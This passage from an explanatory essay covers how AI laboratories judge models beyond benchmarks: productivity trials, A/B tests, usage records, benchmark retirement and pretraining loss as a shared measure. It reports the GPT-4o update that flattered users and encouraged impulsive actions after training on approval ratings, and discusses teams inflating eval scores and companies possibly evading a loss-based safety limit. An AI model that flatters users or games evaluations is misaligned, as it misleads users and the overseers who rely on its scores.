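Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call this an unreliable signal and think the true saving was probably larger. More developers now refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks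 that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

A trial can greatly understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would take equally long by hand, and AI shortens 60 of them by 5% and the other 40 by 60%. Overall, AI saves 27% of the time. The measured saving falls to about 19% if the developer holds back half of those 40 tasks, and to 5% if the developer holds back all of them.

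Developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR considers this problem less serious than the missing people and tasks, but it will grow as people run more agents at once.

As AI improves, fewer people will agree to work without it, and those who refuse are likely to be the ones who benefit most from it. METR could assign AI access by developer instead of by task. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer would join if they might have to do all their work without AI. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay.

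Another solution is to give everyone AI and randomise which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. A laboratory would find this comparison more useful than one between AI and no AI, since it wants to know whether its new model is better than its old one. But the pilot used only one task, which had an exact measure of success, so the figure may not hold for other research.

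### Comparing versions on live users

Companies with a popular product can run a randomised trial without recruiting participants. In an A/B test, they give a random share of users a new version of the model, leave the rest on the old one, and compare the two groups' behaviour. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how people use the product. Unlike visitors who vote on LMArena, these users mostly come with work or questions of their own.

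The company that makes Cursor gets more detailed signals because it can see what happens to the code. It tracks how often users have to correct an agent's work, and has a language model judge from their replies whether they were satisfied. For example, a user who moves on to the next feature probably was, while one who pastes in an error report was not. The company shelved a more expensive model for summarising long sessions after an A/B test showed that it made almost no difference to the agent's quality.

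Live tests can also measure what a single component contributes. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes a test of a search tool that finds code by its meaning. Cursor removed the tool for some users and found that it mattered most for questions about large collections of code.

Signals from actual use are easy to misread. Cursor reported that a new version of its code-completion model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 38% of 79, or about 30. They would get the same amount of useful code with fewer interruptions, which is an improvement. However, a team rewarded only for the acceptance rate could also raise it by having the model suggest only the most obvious code.

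Acceptance also depends on who the users are. Cursor describes a University of Chicago study of tens of thousands of its users, in which more experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code. A rise in acceptance from one month to the next might therefore come from new customers. An A/B test avoids this problem because both versions serve the same mix of users at the same time.

Detecting a small improvement requires many ratings. Suppose 70% of ratings are positive and a better model would raise this to 71%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a company needs about 33,000 ratings for each version. That is easy for ChatGPT but not for a small company, especially as most people never rate an answer. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) proposes training a model to predict users' satisfaction and combining its predictions with the real ratings, so that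 a company needs fewer of them.

### When users reward flattery

The best-documented failure of live testing involved an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

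OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. A laboratory that tests changes one at a time can easily miss this kind of loss, as the invented merge rule showed.

The updated model did well on OpenAI's pre-release evals, none of which specifically tested for flattery. Users in the A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose the good numbers over these impressions and released the model.

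The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that users returned more often to this version, which staff called "HH", and that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. It also reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT. OpenAI's report mentions usage patterns among its A/B measures but doesn't say that return rates determined the company's decision.

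Lambert estimates in Interconnects that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. More signals of the same kind would not have helped much. OpenAI had both trained and tested the model partly on users' approval, so a model that had learned to please people would pass. A test is much better at catching such a model when it measures something that training did not reward.

Real use revealed the problem quickly. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, and started the full withdrawal on Monday. It has since promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

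### What usage records can show

Companies also run observational studies of how people use a model. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work they involve and by whether people hand over a task or work through it with the model. This shows what people use Claude for, but not how well they would have managed without it.

Researchers can try to estimate that from the records. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. The method divides two estimates for each person and day:

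time savings = time the work would have taken without AI / time spent with AI.

The study measured time spent working with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts of the work that succeeded. Its estimates were on average within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but METR had only 34 human estimates to compare them with.

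The savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and METR treats them as rough upper limits on the real gain in productivity. People give AI the tasks it is likely to do well. They also use it for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do, which made up about 47% of the estimated hours in one person's sample. And AI speeds up only part of the day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' work in eight, an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

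Faster coding doesn't necessarily lead to much more finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but total output rose by less. When companies used AI agents, code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and more of the changes needed revision. A laboratory that looked only at the companies' output would underestimate how much its model had improved at writing code.

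Surveys are a cheaper way to ask about effects that records don't capture. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. At the median, they said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in its first trial had been about their own speed. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

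### Judgement after release

Users also judge new models informally. In the Interconnects interview, Ross Taylor said that on the first day of a release he has only the headline benchmark scores, which he mostly distrusts. On the second day, people post results from their own odd tests, such as asking the model to draw a pelican or program a ball bouncing inside a rotating hexagon. He finds these more convincing because most developers won't have prepared for them, though he thinks some do. After a week or two of regular use, he is confident in his verdict.

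Lambert's example in the same conversation is Anthropic's Claude 4. He called the release "so lame" on paper but said it "delivered for everybody". He thought this was bold, because a company that is always raising money can lose investors over disappointing scores.

Models with high scores can also disappoint in actual use. Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its Capabilities Index. The index may still rank the models correctly, since even the best model can fall short of an employee.

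After a week or two, people have tried a model on many tasks that no benchmark includes. But their opinions should be treated with caution, since the developers in METR's first trial had also used AI for real work and misjudged its effect by 39 percentage points. Users may be better at comparing two models they have used than at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI. Their opinions can still depend on what they expected, and the most enthusiastic users tend to be the most visible online.

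Companies see much more of this experience than any single user. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook*, Mark Chen says broad deployment gives OpenAI a sense of where its models fail and how long a task they can handle. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor's staff learned from their users that public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' opinions of the models, so they built their own benchmark, CursorBench. One of its tasks consists of an error report and the word "fix". Anthropic published this account to promote one of its models, but the mismatch fits what other sources report about public coding tests.

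### Speed, cost and secrecy

All these methods bring researchers closer to real use, but none matches a benchmark for speed and ease of repetition:

| Evidence | Typical delay | Main cost | Repeatability | What can distort it | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Hours or days | Building the test | High | Leaked answers, practice, narrow tasks | Public or private |
| Randomised trial | Months | Skilled people's time | Low, because tools change | People and tasks that stay out | Often published |
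| Live comparison | Days or weeks | Exposing users to a worse model | Moderate, for the company | Approval that doesn't reflect quality | Usually private |
| Usage records | Weeks or months | Analysis | Moderate, for the company | People choose when to use AI | Mostly private |
| Judgement after release | One or two weeks | Very little | Low | Expectations and publicity | Partly public |

METR's first trial took about 490 hours of developers' time, which at $150 an hour comes to roughly $74,000 before staff costs. By Lambert's figure, a thorough run of agent evals can cost more, but the trial produced a single comparison with a wide margin of error. The data came from February to June 2025, and within months developers had moved on to more capable tools.

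Secrecy is mainly a problem for outsiders. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and METR had unusually good access. It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore can't check how well that evidence supports the conclusions, whereas anyone can rerun a public benchmark.

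### Checking a fast score against slow evidence

A laboratory makes too many decisions to replace its evals with live tests. The Tülu 3 team scored about 1,000 checkpoints in roughly four months. Giving each one a two-week live test, twenty at a time, would have taken almost two years. Most of those checkpoints were also small experimental models, which customers have no reason to use.

Results that arrive after a release also come too late to guide the work that led to it. By then other teams have built on the model, and if users dislike it, the laboratory has to find out which of its many changes was responsible. An overnight benchmark score for each change is less realistic, but the team gets it in time to drop the change.

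What a laboratory can do with the slower evidence is check whether its fast score still predicts anything. It needs to record the score of every model it releases, and later add a measure from actual use. In this invented example, the measure is the share of an agent's code changes that users keep, taken from an A/B test against the previous version:

| Update | Gain on coding eval (points) | Gain in code kept (points) |
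|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +4 | +1.2 |
| 3 | +6 | +1.6 |
| 4 | +8 | +2.5 |
| 5 | +3 | +1.1 |
| 6 | +5 | +0.2 |
| 7 | +7 | +0.9 |
| 8 | +9 | +0.4 |

Over the first four updates, each point gained on the eval came with a rise of about 0.29 points in code kept by users, and larger eval gains came with larger gains for users. Over the last four, the rise was only 0.11 points per eval point, and the largest eval gain came with one of the smallest gains for users. This gives the laboratory reason to suspect that its teams have learned to raise the score in ways that don't help users. Four updates are too few to prove it, so the next step is to read sessions in which users threw the code away and look for what the eval misses.

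Cursor does something similar. Jain reports that CursorBench's model rankings match those from live measures more closely than public benchmarks' rankings do. A closer match is to be expected, since Cursor built the benchmark from its own engineers' sessions, and the company has an interest in showing that its benchmark is good. But the comparison gives Cursor a reason to trust the score besides how realistic the tasks look.

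A weakness of this check is that laboratories mostly release models that scored well. If every released model scores between 80% and 85%, the eval may seem to predict little, even though it correctly ruled out models that scored 60%. Including older models that customers still use would widen the range of scores.

The live measure can also be wrong. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's evals and its A/B test agreed, but neither revealed the updated model's flattery. When a benchmark and a live measure disagree, the laboratory has to investigate both. It can be more confident in their agreement if it has not used the live measure to train the model.

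## Keeping shared measures useful inside a laboratory

Evidence from real use arrives late, so laboratories also try to prevent problems with their tests by deciding who writes them, who can read them and how long each stays in use. Some researchers would rely more on pretraining loss, which is harder to saturate than a benchmark. A deeper worry is that any shared score makes a laboratory drop ideas it will later need.

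### Separating test writers from model trainers

A team that writes the tests for its own model can leave out whatever the model does badly. In *OpenAI's Research Playbook*, Mark Chen favours having one team write the evals and another train the model, so that the evals team succeeds when it finds tasks the model fails and the training team succeeds when the model passes them. Chen calls this process "inherently adversarial". He also has outside organisations write some of OpenAI's hard mathematics and science evals.

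OpenAI has a Frontier Evals team, which also helps withdraw tests. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* (2026), Olivia Watkins of that team and Mia Glaese, a research vice-president, explain why the company gave up a coding benchmark it had cleaned up itself. Non-specialists at OpenAI write evals too. The company says its internal teams have written dozens for their own products and workflows.

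Separate teams don't prevent every problem. If the trainers can read the test, they can collect near-copies of its tasks. An evals team that earns credit for difficulty may also write tasks that are hard for bad reasons, such as a hidden test that requires a function name nobody mentioned. The separation also doesn't extend to the leadership, because Chen and Jakub Pachocki direct both the research and the choice of evals. A leader who has promised progress has some reason to choose tests that are likely to show it.

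### A public test with a private twin

Chen describes a philosophy that an eval is no longer good once it is public. A laboratory can keep a test hidden, but Jason Wei points out in *Successful language model evals* that this makes it awkward to use. He passes on a suggestion from Chris Manning, a language researcher at Stanford, to write public and private versions of the same test and watch for models whose two scores differ by an unusual amount. Inside a company, all staff can read and run the "public" version, while a few people hold the private one.

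In this invented example, a laboratory writes 2,000 questions and splits them at random into two tests of 1,000. It then scores its current model and two candidates to replace it:

| Model | Public test | Private test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 78.0% | 76.5% | 1.5 |
| Candidate 1 | 84.0% | 77.0% | 7.0 |
| Candidate 2 | 82.0% | 80.0% | 2.0 |

The current model's gap of 1.5 points is not a concern, because the private half may be slightly harder. The change in the gap is more informative. Candidate 1 gained 6 points on the public test but only 0.5 on the private one, so about 5.5 points of its gain are probably specific to the public questions. If each candidate disagrees with the current model on about 12% of questions, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so luck is unlikely to explain a difference of 5.5 points. Candidate 2 is the better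 choice, although Candidate 1 has the higher public score.

With 100 questions in each half, the standard error would be about 4.9 points, and the same result could easily be due to chance. The laboratory therefore has to pay for twice as many questions as it uses in its daily work. It also has to use the private test sparingly, or its teams will gradually fit their models to those questions too.

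Comparing scores on the hidden and visible halves of a benchmark reveals leaked answers and near-copies of particular questions. It doesn't reveal general practice with the format, which raises both scores equally, so a laboratory also needs the equal-practice check described earlier. Hiding half the questions doesn't delay saturation, since a better model improves on both halves.

### Retiring a test by rule

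Wei dropped Natural Questions because most of the remaining failures were the answer key's fault. A laboratory could turn this into a general rule and drop a benchmark once faulty tasks account for half of the best model's failures. If models always fail faulty tasks, this happens when the failure rate falls to twice the share of faulty tasks. A benchmark with 5% faulty tasks should then be dropped when the best model reaches 90%. OpenAI found faults in at least 16.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so its limit would have been about 67%. The best models had passed that level at least six months before OpenAI dropped the benchmark.

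OpenAI didn't know the share of faulty tasks until its audit, but a laboratory can apply the rule without a full audit. Its engineers can review 40 randomly chosen failures of its best model and decide whether the model or the test was at fault in each. The estimated share of failures caused by faulty tests has a standard error of about eight percentage points, which is precise enough unless the true share is close to half.

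It helps to agree on the rule for retiring a benchmark before anyone knows which team will benefit from keeping it, because a team that has spent a year on a benchmark will usually find reasons to continue. The main drawback of retiring a test is that scores on the new one aren't comparable with the old scores. The laboratory can reduce this problem by scoring the same twenty or so checkpoints on both tests before it switches. If the checkpoints rank very differently on the two tests, it should find out why first. It should also audit the new test before adopting it, which OpenAI did not do with SWE-bench Pro.

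### Building new tests quickly

Retiring benchmarks often is practical only if replacements are easy to make. Chen says that one person using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can build a high-quality eval very quickly. A laboratory can then write a test for a weakness that users reported last week, with tasks too new to be in any training data.

A quickly built test may still be a poor one. Wei found model-generated evals finicky. He thought they were useful for quick experiments and for spotting large gains, but he would not have relied on them for a test meant to last. Models were much weaker when he wrote, but a model that writes both the tasks and the answers can still make the same mistake in each, and the test will then look consistent despite the error.

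Making evals easy to build also weakens the separation between the people who write them and the people who train models, because a training team can now write its own. If a change has no real effect and the team tests it on ten new evals, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one will show a gain of two standard errors or more. The team may then believe in good faith that this eval is the one that measures what it was working on. A sensible compromise is to let anyone build evals to look for faults, but to have someone outside the team approve any eval that counts towards a merge.

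### Outsiders inside the company

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that outside evaluators would work inside their companies. These evaluators can see results that the company never publishes, including those of the variants that lost, which makes it much harder for the company to present the best of 27 attempts as a typical one. Their pay and promotion also don't depend on the next model's success, while an internal evals team ultimately reports to people whose careers do depend on it.

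Outside evaluation takes up the company's staff time and risks leaking secrets. Outside readers may also learn little from it, as with METR's heavily redacted report on research at Anthropic. The evaluators mainly study dangerous abilities and safeguards, so they won't normally check whether a new data mix improved the model. A laboratory could ask them to draw 20 of the year's accepted changes at random and rerun the comparisons, which would show how many of those gains were real.

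### Pretraining loss as a shared measure

Pretraining loss avoids several of these problems because it needs no questions, answer key or grader. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives every possible next token a probability. The evaluator notes the probability of "chocolate", does the same for every other token in a text the model has not seen, and averages the negative logarithms:

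L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where N is the number of tokens. This average is also called log-perplexity. A value of 0.69 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of one half.

The loss on a text of a million tokens combines a million small measurements, far more than the 500 passes or failures from a test of 500 tasks, so it changes smoothly as a model improves, even in small models that can't yet solve any task. Measuring it takes little compute, since the model only has to process the text, and it has no obvious ceiling. Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking AI experiments, reports that the team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preferred loss and perplexity to task benchmarks as its core metrics.

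Loss can also coordinate people who don't share an employer. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, contestants compete to train a small language model to a set loss on a fixed collection of web text as fast as possible, using eight graphics processors. Each record comes with its code, so the next contestant can start from it. According to 4o4-ai, contestants set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026.

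The contest is fair because everyone uses the same data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared different data by combining each year's best public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections. They could not judge the results by loss on a fixed text, because a model does better on text that resembles its training data, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks and accepted the extra noise. Better data had cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The models were small, but the finding is a problem for anyone who wants to guide research by loss alone, because loss is most trustworthy for comparing recipes and most of the progress in this experiment came from data.

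### OpenAI's published losses

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed log-perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and for setting shared safety standards. OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The probabilities in this table follow from them:

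| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Model or expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | OpenAI expects further transformative abilities |

GPT-4 and a model that makes mathematical discoveries differ by only seven percentage points in the typical probability they assign to the next token. Nobody could have predicted from these numbers alone which abilities would appear at which level. A laboratory can therefore tell from the loss that a model is improving, but not what it will be good for.

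Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the released models, leaving out an internal one. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The step from GPT-4 to the 0.76 model would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

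The measurements don't reveal the cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that the default explanation should be that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values despite being almost three years apart, which fits this account. A long stall flattens the first line and makes the recovery look more dramatic. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research, so the next year's models will be better evidence than the 13 published so far.

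The measurement itself raises further doubts:

- **One kind of text.** A model trained on more code would predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily improving at anything else.
- **A small sample.** OpenAI acknowledges that it held out little data. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it.
- **Different tokens.** OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. Suppose a passage has 250 tokens and a loss of 0.80 per token, 200 in total. If a new method cuts the same passage into 225 longer tokens and the model predicts it exactly as well, the loss per token rises to 0.89.
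- **No record of spending.** Raschka would like to see the values plotted against training compute. Plotted against dates, they can't separate better methods from bigger budgets.

*OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges other limits. Companies use different test texts, and nobody knows how unpredictable the text inherently is, which determines the lowest possible loss. Near that minimum, a tiny fall in loss might mean a large gain in ability.

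### What loss leaves out

Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports the figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave in reply to Pachocki. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3, so a laboratory choosing between them by loss would have picked the weaker model.

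Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" because it forecasts how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit that companies promise not to cross. A company could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, or it could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. Inside a laboratory that rewards low loss, teams are instead tempted to train on text that resembles the held-out sample. Kaplan proposes tracking other things as well, including the abilities of the finished model and how far AI speeds up AI research.

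OpenAI's perplexity has broken from its earlier trend, while two measures of capability, one of them the Epoch Capabilities Index, have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December on why this happened. METR hypothesises that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Until someone tests that, a laboratory should use loss to guide pretraining decisions and task-based evaluations to judge the finished model.

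### Ideas that look worse at first

Loss and benchmarks both favour work whose results are easy to compare now. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) make the case for this limitation in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine learning conference, using a term from biology. Exaptation is the later use of a trait for something it did not evolve for, as when bones from the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the ear. Ideas can also find new uses, but only if somebody keeps working on them while they seem uncompetitive. Dependence on benchmarks makes that less likely, an effect they call an "exaptation tax".

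OpenAI's reasoning models had this problem in their early years. Lotfi and colleagues add that the inventor of a new method has to rebuild much of the older method's software and training recipes before the two can be compared fairly. Neural machine translation existed in 1997, for example, but statistical methods dominated until computing power, data and training methods had caught up. The LSTM, a type of neural network also published in 1997, attracted little interest for years but later powered voice assistants.

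These cases show that good ideas can wait a long time, but all of these ideas eventually succeeded. Nobody has counted the ideas that scored badly and deserved to. Another of the paper's examples suggests the opposite. A reviewer wrote that the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing realistic images, "may not yet be quite strong enough", but the conference accepted it. Lotfi and colleagues concede that lost innovations are invisible and compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will matter. They also accept that benchmarks aren't the only reason AI research has narrowed.

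Their argument is stronger for safety than for tasks such as recognising a bird in a photograph, where the right answer doesn't depend on who set the test. There is no agreed definition of an aligned or interpretable system, so a laboratory that optimises for the first available safety score may get better at the wrong thing.

Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but add other ways for work to survive:

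- **Several evaluation regimes.** A conference could score papers separately for novelty and for benchmark results, then accept the best from each list. Among papers of nearly equal merit it could choose partly at random, since tired reviewers tend to lean on the same easy signals. Strong disagreement between reviewers would count as a sign that a paper may be worth keeping.
- **Protected venues.** Some journals, conference tracks and career rewards would be reserved for work that existing metrics can't compare, including criticism of the metrics.
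- **Long-term funding.** Grants would last long enough for an idea to mature, and could pay for work that disproves an assumption without offering a replacement.

They wrote these proposals for a research field, but a laboratory could adapt them. Chen says OpenAI looks for bets that unlock "different scaling properties", which suggests a second way to judge a new method: by how fast it improves as training compute grows, as well as by its current score. In this invented example, lower loss is better:

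| Training compute | Established method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| 10,000, if both trends continue | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The new method loses every trial the laboratory has run, so an ordinary merge rule would reject it. But it gains 0.14 from each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 0.10 for the established method, and would be ahead at full size if those rates held. This forecast is fragile, because the lead would vanish if the new method's gain fell to 0.12 beyond the tested range. The forecast justifies paying for one larger trial, but not building the next flagship model on the new method.

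Protected projects use computing power and staff, and most will fail. A laboratory that gives them 10% of its compute has that much less for improvements it could measure within a week. It also needs someone to choose the projects, and without a common score that choice depends on judgement.

### The price of relying on taste

Lotfi and colleagues describe the years from 1956 to 1987 as a period without shared scores. AI researchers pursued many competing approaches but had no accepted way to settle disputes, and the field went through repeated cycles of hype and disappointment. John Pierce's complaint about speech research dates from those years.

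Managers' taste can narrow research as well. Chen says the best research managers judge people partly by whether their ideas match those the managers would have come up with themselves. This may pick out talented researchers, but it will also favour people who think like the managers. He adds that a good researcher has to convince colleagues that an idea is promising, which gives persuasive people an advantage. A weak benchmark score at least counts against a persuasive person's project as much as anyone else's.

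Dividing a budget among several managers is safer than giving it all to one. Lotfi and colleagues cite a formal model of scientific communities in which loosely connected groups take longer to agree than closely connected ones but are more likely to reach the right answer. OpenAI gives its managers flexible pools of computing power, which may have a similar benefit as long as the managers don't all favour the same ideas.

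A laboratory can also keep a record of its managers' judgement. Chen values the write-ups that failed bets produce, and a written forecast before each bet would make them more useful, because people tend to remember having had doubts after a bet fails. But such a record takes a long time to become informative. If each bet has a 30% chance of success, about one manager in seven will get at least five successes out of ten by luck alone. A team can test ten changes to a small model in a few days, but OpenAI needed about three years to turn its bet on reasoning into a product. Few managers will make enough bets of that size to show whether their judgement is good.
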